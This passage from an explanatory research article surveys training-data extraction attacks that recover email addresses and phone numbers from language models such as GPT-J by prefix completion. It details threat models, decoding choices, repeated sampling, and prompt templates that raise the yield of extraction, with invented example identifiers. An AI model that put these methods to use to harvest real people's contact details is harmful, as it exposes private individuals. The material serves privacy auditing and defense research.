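# Extracting personal identifiers from language models by prefix completion: the effect of prefix length and decoding

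## How a language model continues a text and when it leaks an identifier

Training data extraction is the recovery of training text from a language model's output. It becomes a privacy problem when the text includes an identifier, which is a string that singles out or reaches a particular person, such as an email address or a phone number. Research papers usually call this PII, for personally identifiable information. The simplest extraction method is prefix completion, in which an attacker types the opening words of a document that may have been in the training data and checks whether the model writes the rest, including the identifier. The measured success rate depends a good deal on how long the opening is, how the software picks each next word, and whether ten copies of one address count as ten leaks or as one.

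### Tokens, probabilities and training

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model returns a probability for every token that could come next (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2026). To produce text, software picks one token, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. A common English word is usually a single token, while an unusual surname or an email address breaks into several. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) reports about 0.29 tokens per byte in a large collection of mostly English text, so fifty tokens, a length that recurs in these experiments, come to roughly 170 characters, or two or three lines of an email.

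The probabilities come from pretraining. Developers run the model over billions of tokens of text and, at each position, compute a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. They then adjust the model's parameters to lower that loss. Better predictions lower the loss whether the model is predicting a phone number or applying a rule of grammar, so the procedure does not distinguish between the two. Web text contains many phone numbers and email addresses, and Jurafsky and Martin note that attempts to filter them out do not always succeed.

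Fine-tuning trains a model further on a smaller collection of text chosen for a particular purpose, such as instructions paired with good replies, or a hospital's own records. It can therefore add private text that was never on the web to the training data. A model that has only been pretrained, known as a base model, continues whatever text it receives, so it is well suited to a prefix test.

### How the next token is chosen

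Suppose that one training document ends with this invented signature:

> Marta Ellingsby
> Purchasing, Northquay Timber
> Email: mellingsby@northquay.example

An attacker has the text of a training document up to and including "Email:". This text is a true prefix because it is copied exactly from the document, and the address that follows it is the target. Decoding is the step that turns the model's probabilities into an actual token. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate it with a vocabulary of four words with probabilities 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Here, the same numbers are the probabilities of four ways to begin the address: "marta", "m", "info" and "sales". After "m", the model gives 0.90 to "ellingsby" and 0.10 to ".ellingsby". After "marta", it gives 0.40 to ".ellingsby" and 0.20 to each of three other endings. The domain then follows with probability 1.

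The probability of a whole continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For the true address that is 0.33 × 0.90, or about 0.30. For marta.ellingsby@northquay.example it is 0.44 × 0.40, or about 0.18.

Greedy decoding always takes the most likely next token. Here it takes "marta", then ".ellingsby", and produces an address that is not in the document, even though the true address has a higher overall probability. Running the same prefix again gives the same continuation. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) shows the same failure in a real model with 12 billion parameters. The greedy continuation matched the training text for 36 tokens, missed one token that the model ranked second, and did not return to the training text.

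Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability. The attacker would get the true address in about three attempts out of ten. Several settings change these odds.

Before drawing a token, the software divides the model's raw score for each token by a number *T*, the temperature, then converts the scores to probabilities. This is equivalent to raising each original probability to the power 1/*T* and rescaling the results to sum to one. A low temperature makes the most likely token even more likely, and sampling approaches greedy decoding as *T* nears zero. A high temperature brings the probabilities closer together. At *T* = 10, the four openings have probabilities of 0.27, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.23.

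Top-k sampling keeps only the *k* most likely tokens, rescales their probabilities and draws among them. Top-p sampling, introduced as nucleus sampling in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to more than *p*, so the number of tokens kept varies from step to step. With *p* = 0.8, it keeps three opening tokens in the example, because "marta" and "m" have a combined probability of only 0.77, but after "m" it keeps only "ellingsby".

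Beam search involves no chance. At each step it extends a fixed number of partial continuations and keeps the most probable results. If it keeps two, both "marta" and "m" remain after the first step, and one token later "mellingsby" is more probable than the continuation that began with "marta".

| Decoding | Chances of "marta", "m", "info", "sales" at the first step | Chance of the true address in one attempt |
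|---|---|---|
| Greedy | always "marta" | 0 |
| Sampling, temperature 1 | 0.44, 0.33, 0.15, 0.08 | 0.30 |
| Sampling, temperature 0.5 | 0.59, 0.32, 0.07, 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Sampling, temperature 0.1 | 0.95, 0.05, 0, 0 | 0.05 |
| Top-k, *k* = 2 | 0.57, 0.43, 0, 0 | 0.39 |
| Top-p, *p* = 0.8 | 0.48, 0.36, 0.16, 0 | 0.36 |
| Beam search, two places | keeps "marta" and "m" | 1 |

The last column is the extraction probability, the chance that one continuation of a given prefix reproduces the target. Removing unlikely tokens raises this probability as long as every token of the target is kept. With *k* = 1 or *p* = 0.4, only "marta" is left, and the probability drops to zero.

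### The attack, and who could carry it out

In outline, a prefix attack runs as follows.

1. The attacker obtains the opening of a record that was, or may have been, in the training data.
2. The attacker submits it to the model as a prompt and requests one or more continuations. The number requested is the query budget.
3. A program searches each continuation for strings with the format of an email address or a phone number.
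4. The attacker, or a researcher playing the part, checks each string against the training data.

In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) describe a common threat model, a set of assumptions about what an attacker can see and do. Their attacker has black-box access, which means he can send prompts and read the replies, as any customer of a public text service can, but cannot see the model's parameters or token probabilities. They search only the continuation for identifiers, so an address that the attacker typed does not count as a leak. Researchers often give themselves access to the token probabilities as well, which they can multiply to get the probability of extracting a known target, as in the example above, without generating any text.

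Extracting an identifier by prefix completion requires a suitable prefix, which can come from several sources. Someone might hold part of a leaked file, cut off before the contact details, or a redacted copy with the numbers blacked out but the surrounding words intact. Someone else might know how a colleague's messages always end and try that wording in the hope of getting a private number. An auditor working for the developer can take prefixes from the training data to test what the model will reveal. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) point out in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* that privacy audits of new models often include tests for memorized personal information.

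The auditor already has the true prefix, but it is a strong assumption that anyone else does. An attacker needs the exact words that come before the identifier, and a person who has those words will usually have the identifier too. Makhlouf and colleagues therefore treat true prefixes as something a real adversary rarely has, and include them to show what an attacker gains from the extra knowledge.

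*PII-Scope* (Nakka, Frikha and colleagues, 2024) describes weaker attackers. One knows only the target's name and must write a prompt such as "The email address of Marta Ellingsby is". Others also have the names and addresses of a few other people in the training data, or true prefixes from other people's records, and put these before the question. *Surprise Masking* (2026) gives its attacker about three quarters of the private value itself but none of the surrounding document. All of these inputs are prefixes because the model continues them, but a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing which kind the experimenter used.

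### Discoverable and extractable memorization

Two definitions of memorization recur in this literature, and *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) states both formally. If a training text consists of a prefix *p* followed by a string *x*, the model has discoverably memorized *x* if it produces *x* when prompted with *p*. It has extractably memorized *x* if an adversary without access to the training data can construct a prompt, not necessarily *p*, that makes it produce *x*.

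Discoverable memorization is easy to test on a large scale with access to the training data. *How much more extraction risk do we find* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual test, which takes a prefix of 50 tokens, generates 50 more by greedy decoding, and requires an exact match. Extractable memorization is closer to what a real attacker could do, but no one can try every prompt, so an experiment finds only what its own prompts reveal. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) therefore treats the discoverable figure as a loose upper bound on total memorization and the yield of extraction attacks as a loose lower bound. The discoverable figure can still be too low, because the greedy test does not count text such as Marta Ellingsby's address, which an attacker who samples would see within a few attempts.

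Identifiers need an adapted version of these tests because they are much shorter than 50 tokens. Borkar and colleagues count an email address as extracted if it occurs both in the training data and anywhere in the model's output. Nasr and colleagues require a match of at least 50 tokens to rule out coincidence. They found no accidental overlap longer than 25 tokens between newly written news articles and an older training set, and doubled that figure to be safe. An address of four or five tokens is too short for this protection, and if every address at a company follows the same pattern, the model may have guessed it rather than memorized it.

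### Four ways to count

Suppose an experimenter targets five people in the training data and requests two continuations for each. The names and addresses are again invented.

| Output | Prefix from the record of | Address in the continuation | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ellingsby | mellingsby@northquay.example | yes |
| 2 | Ellingsby | mellingsby@northquay.example | yes |
| 3 | Varrowe | t.varrowe@northquay.example | no |
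| 4 | Varrowe | mellingsby@northquay.example | yes |
| 5 | Hallorant | none | |
| 6 | Hallorant | piet@hallorant.example | yes |
| 7 | Okenfold | dlundry@northquay.example | yes |
| 8 | Okenfold | t.varrowe@northquay.example | no |
| 9 | Sattery | none | |
| 10 | Sattery | k.sattery@northquay.example | no |

The total count, including repeats, is eight, and the count of distinct addresses is five. Three of those five are verified identifiers, meaning that they occur in the training data. The other two have the right format but do not occur in the training data. The extraction rate is the share of targeted people whose own identifier the model output. Here it is two in five, or 40 per cent, because the model output the identifiers of Ellingsby and Hallorant.

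These numbers can differ widely. Nasr and colleagues prefer to count unique memorized strings, because a model that repeated one memorized passage thousands of times would have a high share of memorized output but reveal almost nothing. Invented addresses can also distort the results. Makhlouf and colleagues report that a model given the prompt "please send an email to" will almost always write something that looks like an address, whether or not the address exists. The extraction rate also leaves out anyone who was not a target. Output 7 exposes the address of a colleague named Lundry, who was not among the five targets, so her address is included in the verified count but not in the extraction rate.

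The extraction rate also depends on the query budget. If the experimenter had stopped after one continuation per person, Hallorant's address would not have appeared and the rate would have been 20 per cent. *Surprise Masking* uses a budget of 128 continuations for each of 100 planted private values, and counts a value as recovered if any of its 128 continuations reproduces it exactly.

### The Enron emails and the Pile

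Most of the experiments draw their identifiers from the Enron emails, which became public during the legal investigation of the American energy company Enron. In *Introducing the Enron Corpus*, Klimt and Yang (2004) counted 619,446 raw messages belonging to 158 users. A version of the emails forms part of the Pile, a training collection that Gao and colleagues assembled from 22 sources. The emails make up 0.88 of its 825 gibibytes, and each full pass over the Pile includes them twice. GPT-Neo, GPT-J and Pythia, three families of open models that appear repeatedly below, were all trained on the Pile.

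These models are small and old by current standards, but researchers still use them because anyone can search their training data. Researchers need that search to find true prefixes to submit and to tell reliably whether an address was leaked or invented. An earlier team that attacked GPT-2, whose training data is not public, had to confirm each find by hand with web searches, and the text they verified amounted to only about 0.00001 per cent of the training set. Tests with true prefixes on other models gave figures near 1 per cent. Nasr and colleagues reran the same kind of attack on open models and checked the output automatically against the training data. They concluded that most of the gap arose because the attacks had extracted far more training text than anyone could confirm.

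According to the Library of Congress record for the research copy of the Enron emails, its editors deleted some messages at the request of affected employees and replaced invalid addresses with ones of the form user@enron.com whenever they could work out the recipient's name. A match with the Enron data therefore proves that a string was in the corpus, but not that it was somebody's working address, though it usually was.

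## GPT-Neo and GPT-J: longer prefixes recover more training text

Early experimenters made leaks easy to verify by planting the secret themselves. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) added one sentence containing a social security number to five megabytes of financial news. They then trained a small model, with about 600,000 parameters, to predict the text one character at a time. Given the opening of the sentence and the first two to four digits of the number, the model completed the rest with both greedy decoding and beam search. The researchers had stopped training when the model performed best on unseen text, so overtraining does not explain the result. In another test, they planted a random nine-digit number and compared its probability with those of the other possible numbers. The planted number ranked first and was about fifteen times as probable as the runner-up,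 which differed from it by one digit. They also extracted credit card numbers from a model trained on the Enron emails.

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tried to recover text from GPT-2 that nobody had planted. They had no true prefixes to submit. Some of the text they recovered was personal information, including phone numbers. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) report in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* that the attack recovered about 600 memorized passages from a 40-gigabyte training set. To better estimate how much a model memorizes, they used models whose training data they could search.

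### Half a million passages from the Pile

Carlini and colleagues tested four models trained on the Pile: GPT-Neo with 125 million, 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters, and GPT-J with 6 billion. They varied the length of the true prefix but otherwise used the usual test, with greedy decoding and an exact match on the next 50 tokens.

Running this test on the whole Pile would have taken a single graphics processor over 30 years, so the researchers sampled it. They wanted to study repetition as well as prefix length, but a uniform sample of 50,000 passages would have contained hardly any text that occurs hundreds of times. They therefore sorted passages into narrow bands by number of occurrences and drew 1,000 from each band. One band held passages that occur between 6 and 8 times, and another held those that occur between 724 and 861 times. They repeated the draw for passages of different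 lengths, in steps of 50 tokens up to 500, which gave roughly 500,000 passages in total. The prefix was everything except the last 50 tokens of a passage, so the longest prefix was 450 tokens.

With 50 tokens of prefix, GPT-J reproduced 33 per cent of the targets. With 450 tokens it reproduced 65 per cent.

Between 50 and 450 tokens, the rate rose log-linearly, so each doubling of the prefix added about the same number of percentage points. The rate rose by 32 points over about 3.2 doublings, or about 10 points per doubling. A log-linear line through the two endpoints gives about 43 per cent at 100 tokens, 53 at 200 and 63 at 400. Lengthening the prefix from 50 to 100 tokens therefore adds as much as lengthening it from 200 to 400. The paper's introduction describes extraction as "orders of magnitude easier" with a longer context, which is hard to reconcile with a rate that doubled.

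Longer prefixes in this design come from longer passages, which might be easier to reproduce. To rule this out, Carlini and colleagues held passage length fixed and varied only the prefix. The curves for passages of 100 to 500 tokens were nearly identical.

The 33 and 65 per cent apply only to the main sample, which was full of heavily repeated text. In a uniform sample of the Pile, GPT-J reproduced only 7 per cent of the targets, even with prefixes of 950 tokens. Some of that was ordinary prediction, since GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on a different collection of web text, got 2 per cent of the same targets right. It also did nearly twice as well with 950 tokens of prefix as with 50, so part of the benefit of a long prefix does not come from memorization. That part seems to be small in the main sample, where GPT-2 completed about 6 per cent of the passages and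 the GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40 per cent. Most of GPT-2's successes were number sequences, stock phrases and repetitions of the same few tokens. Allowing for such cases, Carlini and colleagues estimated that at least 1 per cent of the Pile was extractable from GPT-J.

Some memorized text appears only when the prompt is long enough, which "Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models" calls the discoverability phenomenon. This makes extraction harder for an attacker, who will rarely have an exact 100-token prefix. The paper suggests that companies could reduce the risk by limiting prompt length, but few would want to now that people paste whole documents into these systems. The phenomenon also makes auditing harder, because a test with short prefixes will miss text that the model has memorized.

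### Model size, repetition and the matching rule

Extraction also rose log-linearly with model size. A model with ten times as many parameters reproduced 19 percentage points more of the main sample, or nearly 6 points per doubling. Repetition had a similar effect for passages that occurred between 2 and 900 times. The models seldom reproduced passages that occurred only a few times, though they did reproduce some.

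These relations held within the GPT-Neo family but less consistently in others. Meta trained its OPT models on a deduplicated dataset that overlaps with the Pile. The 66-billion-parameter OPT model reproduced less of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model did. Carlini and colleagues could not tell whether careful data preparation or a slightly different mix of text explained this. An extraction rate measured on one family therefore does not reliably predict the rate in another, even when the second is much larger.

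Beam search recovered only slightly more training text than greedy decoding. Keeping 100 partial continuations at each step raised the extraction rate by just under 2 percentage points on average and by 5.6 at most. The experiments excluded random sampling on the grounds that it tends to produce more novel text and the goal was to find as much memorized text as possible, a decision that later work questioned.

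The matching rule mattered much more. Two training documents can share a prefix and then diverge, and the strict rule used in the main test counts an output as a failure if it matches the wrong document. Carlini and colleagues also tried a looser test, which accepts an output if it follows the prefix anywhere in the Pile. Among passages with 100 occurrences, 32.6 per cent of outputs passed the looser test and 15.8 per cent passed the strict one. They kept the strict rule for their main results because searching 800 gigabytes for every output took too much computation. The strict rule can also count a corrected error as a failure. One training passage contained the cut-off word "Kingdo"; the smallest model reproduced it, while the two largest wrote "Kingdom" and so failed.

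The choice of rule matters for identifiers because colleagues at one company may have nearly identical signatures, and a prefix from one person's email can make the model produce another's address. The strict rule counts this as a failure, even though the model has exposed someone's address.

### Newer models and whole books

Since GPT-J's release in 2021, researchers have repeated the measurement on larger open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The most extensive study, *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025), tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. The researchers took a 50-token prefix every ten characters in each book and calculated the probability that top-k sampling with *k* = 40 would produce the next 50 tokens. They counted those tokens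 as extracted if the probability was at least 0.1 per cent.

The rates were low on random passages from Books3. The highest was about 0.6 per cent, for Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. But these rates are averages, and the results varied widely between books. Cooper and colleagues also computed coverage, the share of a book's characters within at least one extracted target. Coverage from this model was below 2 per cent for most of the 200 books but about 96 per cent for the first Harry Potter novel.

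They then varied the prefix from 25 to 800 tokens on four of the books. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, coverage from the large Llama model rose from about 12.5 per cent with 50 tokens to nearly 80 per cent with 800. Coverage rose little for Junot Díaz's *This Is How You Lose Her*, which the model had barely memorized. The gains slowed as the prefix grew, and some stretches of text were not recovered at any length. Coverage is a looser measure than the GPT-J rate, because overlapping windows give each character many chances to count and one success in a thousand is enough. The 80 per cent therefore cannot be compared with GPT-J's 65, but in both cases longer prefixes recovered more text.

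Cooper and colleagues tested whether 800 tokens of context would let a good model guess the next 50 without having seen them, using books published in 2025, after the Llama models' training data ended. In one of these novels, apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations, every target had less than a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of being generated, whatever the prefix length. A longer prefix therefore helps a model produce 50 tokens of distinctive prose only if the model has memorized them.

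The attacker needs to supply only the start of a long prefix, because the model's own output can provide the rest. Cooper and colleagues started with the opening words "Mr. and Mrs. D" and used beam search to generate 50 tokens at a time, adding each batch to the prompt. This produced a nearly exact copy of the whole Harry Potter novel. Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization*, rebuilt *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* in much the same way from its first 500 tokens, using the Llama 3 70B family. Their extraction rates were higher for more popular books, which probably have more copies in the training data. Models probably memorize few private documents in full.

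Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026), in *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, found the same effect of prefix length in three smaller models fine-tuned to follow instructions. They used 50,000 passages of web text from the Pile with prefixes of 32, 64 and 128 tokens, and each increase made the following 32 tokens more probable. They also put an unrelated or loosely related document in front of the prefix, as happens when a chatbot looks something up before it answers. This changed the results noticeably for short prefixes and much less for long ones. However, they count a passage as exposed if the model has at least about a one-in-nine-million chance of producing it, so many of these passages would never appear in practice.

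The rates for GPT-J and the coverage figures for books count only exact matches. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) reports substantially more memorization when small deviations are allowed. Counting near matches makes sense for a novel but not for an email address, because an address with one wrong letter either doesn't work or belongs to someone else.

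### Why context helps, and what changes with a shorter target

A longer prefix matches fewer documents. "Email:" appears in many signatures, so after it the model spreads its probability over many possible addresses. Adding the line "Purchasing, Northquay Timber" leaves only a few candidates, and adding "Marta Ellingsby" above it leaves one. If the model has memorized that signature, each additional line makes the tokens of her address more probable.

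Small gains per token multiply over a long target. Suppose, for simplicity, that every token of a target has the same probability.

| Probability of each token | Chance of a whole 50-token passage | Chance of a whole 10-token identifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.5% | 35% |
| 0.95 | 7.7% | 60% |
| 0.99 | 61% | 90% |

If a longer prefix raises the probability of each token from 0.90 to 0.99, a 50-token passage becomes more than a hundred times as likely, but a 10-token identifier becomes less than three times as likely. Length also affects greedy decoding, because a single wrong token prevents a match and the 50-token passage has five times as many places for an error.

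This might suggest that identifiers are easier to extract than passages, but their tokens are also harder to predict. Much of a 50-token passage follows from grammar and common phrases, whereas grammar does not help predict the next digit of a phone number. The passages that all four models reproduced were mostly code or heavily copied text such as software licences. The 33 and 65 per cent also come from a sample weighted towards repeated text, while a private number may occur only once or twice. The rate for identifiers could therefore be well above or well below that for passages.

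The shape of the curve may also differ. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) tested how often models predict just the next token of well-known texts, using prefixes of 4 to 24 tokens. Accuracy tended to level off beyond 24 tokens, far earlier than in the tests with 50-token targets. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) directly compared targets of different lengths and found that four-token names gain less from a longer prefix than 50-token passages do. But many of those names were phrases like "United States of America", which a model can produce without much prompting. Private phone numbers and email addresses are rarer, and researchers measured the effect of prefix length on them separately, using GPT-J and the Enron emails.

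## GPT-J and the Enron emails: recovering phone numbers and email addresses

In *PII-Compass*, Nakka, Frikha and colleagues (2024) tested how often GPT-J completes a real phone number from the Enron emails. The same team ran a similar test for email addresses in *PII-Scope*. Both papers start with greedy decoding and lengthen the true prefix from 5 to 150 tokens. The two resulting curves can be compared with the one Carlini and colleagues found for 50-token passages.

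### Phone numbers

For *PII-Compass*, Nakka and colleagues started from about 3,100 names and phone numbers that an earlier team had extracted from the emails with GPT-4. Some people had several numbers, possibly including fax lines, so the researchers kept only the 2,080 people with a single ten-digit number. They set aside 128 whose emails the attacker would hold in some tests, and targeted the other 1,952. They checked only a few of the pairs by hand, so some people may still be listed with the wrong number.

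For each person, the longest prefix was the 150 tokens before the phone number's first appearance in an email that also contained the person's name. Shorter prefixes kept only the tokens nearest the number. GPT-J then generated 25 tokens. A program looked for a phone number in the output, removed any brackets and hyphens, and counted a success only if every digit matched.

| Prefix length in tokens | Phone numbers recovered, out of 1,952 | Extraction rate |
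|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 10 | 2 | 0.10% |
| 25 | 38 | 1.95% |
| 50 | 76 | 3.89% |
| 100 | 109 | 5.58% |
| 150 | 116 | 5.94% |

Ten tokens of a signature may contain little more than a job title and the word "Phone". A 25-token prefix will more often include the person's name or company, which probably explains the increase from two people to 38.

Random guessing cannot explain these results. Even if the prefix reveals the area code and the next three digits, 10,000 possible numbers remain, so guessing the last four digits at random would be right, on average, for fewer than one of the 1,952 people.

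### Who belongs in the email test

Email addresses are much easier to guess than phone numbers, so the results depend more on which addresses are tested. Huang, Shao and Chang (2022), in *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?*, built the list that later studies use. They extracted addresses from the bodies of the Enron emails and matched them to names with a database from the University of California, Berkeley. They left out Enron's own addresses because these follow an obvious pattern (first name, dot, last name). They also dropped any address whose domain, the part after the @ sign, appeared fewer than three times, because some of their tests needed other people at the same domain. Their paper reports 3,238 pairs of names and addresses, while later papers report 3,333.

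Many of the remaining email addresses are guessable. In one test, Huang and colleagues gave the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo the names and email addresses of five other people at the target's domain. The model got 37 per cent of the targets' addresses right, but a simple rule based on common naming patterns got 47 per cent.

In *PII-Scope*, Nakka and colleagues found only 404 email domains among the 3,333 people on the list. About 45 per cent of the people had addresses at the 30 most common domains, including 288 at the largest, a free webmail service. This is a problem for any test in which the attacker starts with a few other people's addresses, because those examples may reveal the target's domain. The researchers therefore kept one person per domain. They removed 32 of these 404 people because their recorded names were too short or unclear, gave the details of 64 others to the attacker,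 and evaluated the remaining 308.

The smaller list prevents this kind of contamination but makes the results less precise. Each person accounts for about 0.3 percentage points, and a rate near 20 per cent has a margin of error of about 4.5 points.

### Email addresses with one greedy attempt

With greedy decoding, GPT-J recovered 1.0 per cent of the 308 addresses from a 5-token prefix, 3.9 per cent from 10 tokens, 8.1 from 25, 13.0 from 50 and 19.8 from 100. From 150 tokens it recovered the addresses of 66 people, or 21.4 per cent, though the text of *PII-Scope* gives 21.5.

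At every length, these rates are well above those for phone numbers. *PII-Scope* suggests that this is partly because an email address, unlike a phone number, often contains some form of its owner's name. The prefix may also mention the company, which helps the model guess the domain. When Huang and colleagues gave GPT-Neo 200-token prefixes, 243 of the 285 addresses it got right followed a common naming pattern. A correct email address is therefore weaker evidence of memorization than a correct phone number.

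Both curves level off after about 100 tokens. Some slowing is expected on a log-linear curve, because going from 100 to 150 tokens is only about 0.6 of a doubling. But the last step added only five email addresses and seven phone numbers, compared with the roughly 12 and 19 it would have added if the rate of gain per doubling from 50 to 100 tokens had continued.

Five people is a small sample, but a larger test gave a similar result. In *Private Memorization Editing*, Ruzzetti, Xompero and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-J on all 3,333 addresses with prefixes of 50, 100 and 200 tokens. The table compares their counts with those of Huang and colleagues for three smaller models.

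| Model | Parameters | Correct addresses, 50 tokens | 100 tokens | 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | 125 million | 29 | 28 | 36 |
| GPT-Neo | 1.3 billion | 98 | 148 | 179 |
| GPT-Neo | 2.7 billion | 177 | 246 | 285 |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 353 | 476 | 537 |

With GPT-J, the first doubling of the prefix recovered 123 more email addresses, and the second recovered 61 more. The two larger GPT-Neo models also gained less from the second doubling. For 50-token passages, by contrast, each doubling of the prefix, up to 450 tokens, added about ten percentage points. Identifiers seem to benefit from extra context mainly over the first 100 or so tokens, by which point the prefix usually includes whatever distinguishes the email from similar ones.

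Short prefixes may also contribute. *PII-Compass* padded each prefix to match the longest one, which suggests that some emails had fewer than 150 tokens before the number. For those people, a longer setting would have added no text.

The larger test also shows that cutting the list to one person per domain did not make the true-prefix attack harder. Given a 100-token prefix, GPT-J recovered 19.8 per cent of the addresses on the short list and 14.3 per cent of those on the full one, although Ruzzetti and colleagues let it generate 100 tokens and *PII-Scope* only 25. One possible reason is that a company's name often appears in a signature, while the text around a webmail address does not indicate which service the person uses.

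### Correct addresses among all the addresses generated

Ruzzetti and colleagues instead report correct addresses as a share of those the model generated. With 50-token prefixes, GPT-J got 353 of 2,827 addresses right (12.5 per cent). It got 476 of 2,932 right with 100 tokens (16.2 per cent) and 537 of 2,951 with 200 (18.2 per cent). Longer prefixes thus had little effect on how often the model generated an address, but made the address more likely to be correct.

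This measure is closer to what an attacker would see. At 100 tokens, about five out of six addresses were wrong, and nothing in the output distinguished them from the correct ones. Addresses that belonged to other people in the training data were also counted as wrong.

They also collected 4,503 phone numbers from the web pages in the Pile. Of the phone numbers that GPT-J generated, 3.2 per cent were correct with prefixes of 50 tokens, 3.9 per cent with 100 and 5.0 per cent with 200. The rates in *PII-Compass* have a different denominator, but both sets of rates are far below those for email addresses.

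Beam search made no clear difference to the email results. It recovered 346, 476 and 515 addresses at the three lengths, compared with 353, 476 and 537 for greedy decoding. This agrees with the small gain that Carlini and colleagues found for longer passages. The test scored only one answer per prefix with either method, so it does not show how much an attacker could gain from repeated sampling.

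Ruzzetti and colleagues mainly wanted to test a defence. They edited the model's parameters so that it would write a placeholder instead of a memorized identifier. After this edit, GPT-J produced at most one of the targeted email addresses at each prefix length.

### Sixty-four draws instead of one

For *PII-Scope*, Nakka and colleagues repeated the email test with top-k sampling at *k* = 40. They requested 64 continuations of each prefix and counted a person's address as recovered if any of them contained it.

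| Prefix length in tokens | One greedy attempt | At least one success in 64 draws |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| 10 | 3.9% | 8.1% |
| 25 | 8.1% | 17.2% |
| 50 | 13.0% | 26.6% |
| 100 | 19.8% | 31.5% |
| 150 | 21.4% | 36.0% |

With prefixes of 10 to 50 tokens, sampling about doubled the number of people whose email address appeared. Sixty-four samples from a 50-token prefix exposed more people than one greedy attempt from a 150-token prefix, so an attacker can partly make up for a short prefix with more queries. With a five-token prefix, sampling recovered the address in only one more case, presumably because so short a prefix contains almost nothing that identifies the person.

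The researchers then pooled the draws for the four longest prefixes, making 256 queries per person. At least one draw was correct for 120 people, or 39.0 per cent of the targets. That is only nine more people than 64 draws from the 150-token prefix had found, so most of the gain came from sampling the longest prefix.

*PII-Scope* describes the 39.0 per cent as a 2.5-fold improvement over a single query. Its baseline is 15.6 per cent, the best result from any one of the 256 sampled queries. But greedy decoding also uses a single query and recovered 21.4 per cent at 150 tokens, which makes the improvement 1.8-fold. A single random draw tends to do worse than greedy decoding because it sometimes picks a less likely token.

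The choice of baseline also affects the paper's largest gain for email addresses. When the prompts contained only the target's name, the recovery rate rose from 2.6 per cent for the best sampled query to 14.0 per cent after 256 queries, a 5.4-fold increase. The increase is about 3.6-fold when measured against the best greedy prompt, which reached 3.9 per cent. Both increases are large and support the paper's conclusion that single-query tests underestimate leakage.

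Another table in *PII-Scope* gives 33.6 per cent for the pooled run instead of 39.0. The higher figure is probably correct, because 120 of the 308 people is 39.0 per cent, and no whole number of people gives 33.6 per cent.

The 39.0 per cent is the share of people whose address appears somewhere in the output of 256 queries. An attacker would correctly identify fewer, because the output may contain many different addresses for each person and the attacker must work out which, if any, is correct. For 188 of the 308 people, none was correct. *PII-Scope* suggests ranking the candidates by the probability the model assigns them, or checking them by hand. Ranking would probably lose part of the gain, because the most probable candidate is often the one greedy decoding would have produced anyway. An attacker could also write to every address, but this takes effort and might alert the target.

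Repeated sampling also recovered more phone numbers. In a sample of 436 people, Nakka and colleagues recovered 11.7 per cent of the numbers after 256 draws from true prefixes, compared with 4.1 per cent for the best single draw. The 256-draw rate is about twice the greedy rate in *PII-Compass*, although the two samples differ. Results were similar for the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, at 35.7 per cent for email addresses and 12.4 per cent for phone numbers.

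### Prompts that contain only a name

An attacker who has none of the target's emails can still ask the model for the identifier using the target's name. Huang and colleagues say this tests association, the model's ability to connect an identifier with its owner, rather than its ability to continue a text it has memorized.

The attack almost never recovered phone numbers. In *PII-Compass*, Nakka and colleagues tried six prompts, such as "the phone number of" followed by the name and "is", and each recovered between one and three of the 1,952 numbers. Of 128 further prompts written by GPT-4, the best recovered four numbers, and all 128 together recovered 18. A single greedy attempt with a 50-token true prefix recovered 76. Sampling the original six prompts 128 times each raised the recovery rate to between 0.2 and 1.3 per cent.

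Name-only prompts did better with email addresses, but mainly when the prompts resembled the emails. In *PII-Scope*, three of the four prompts recovered between 0.3 and 1.3 per cent of the addresses. The fourth, which imitated the header of a forwarded message, recovered 3.9 per cent. It contained a line reading "Original Message", then "From:", the person's name and the opening bracket before the address. Sampling 64 times raised its rate to 12.3 per cent.

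Huang and colleagues had already found that the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo recovered 40 addresses when the prompt included the extra header text, but none when it contained only the name and the opening bracket. If the model had been relying on a link between each name and its address, the two prompts should have worked about equally well, so the researchers concluded that it was mostly continuing memorized sequences. An attacker who knows how Enron's mail software formatted a header in effect already has a short piece of the true prefix.

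To check whether the model was just guessing, Huang and colleagues used the same prompt with the names of people whose addresses were not in the training data. The success rate fell from 1.24 to 0.19 per cent, so most of the 40 correct addresses probably depended on the training data.

### Adding another person's true prefix

The main idea of *PII-Compass* is to put part of a different person's email in front of the name-only prompt. In the earlier example, the attacker might have an email that breaks off just before Varrowe's phone number. He submits that text followed by "The phone number of Marta Ellingsby is". The borrowed text contains nothing about Ellingsby's number, but it places the name-only prompt in the middle of an Enron email.

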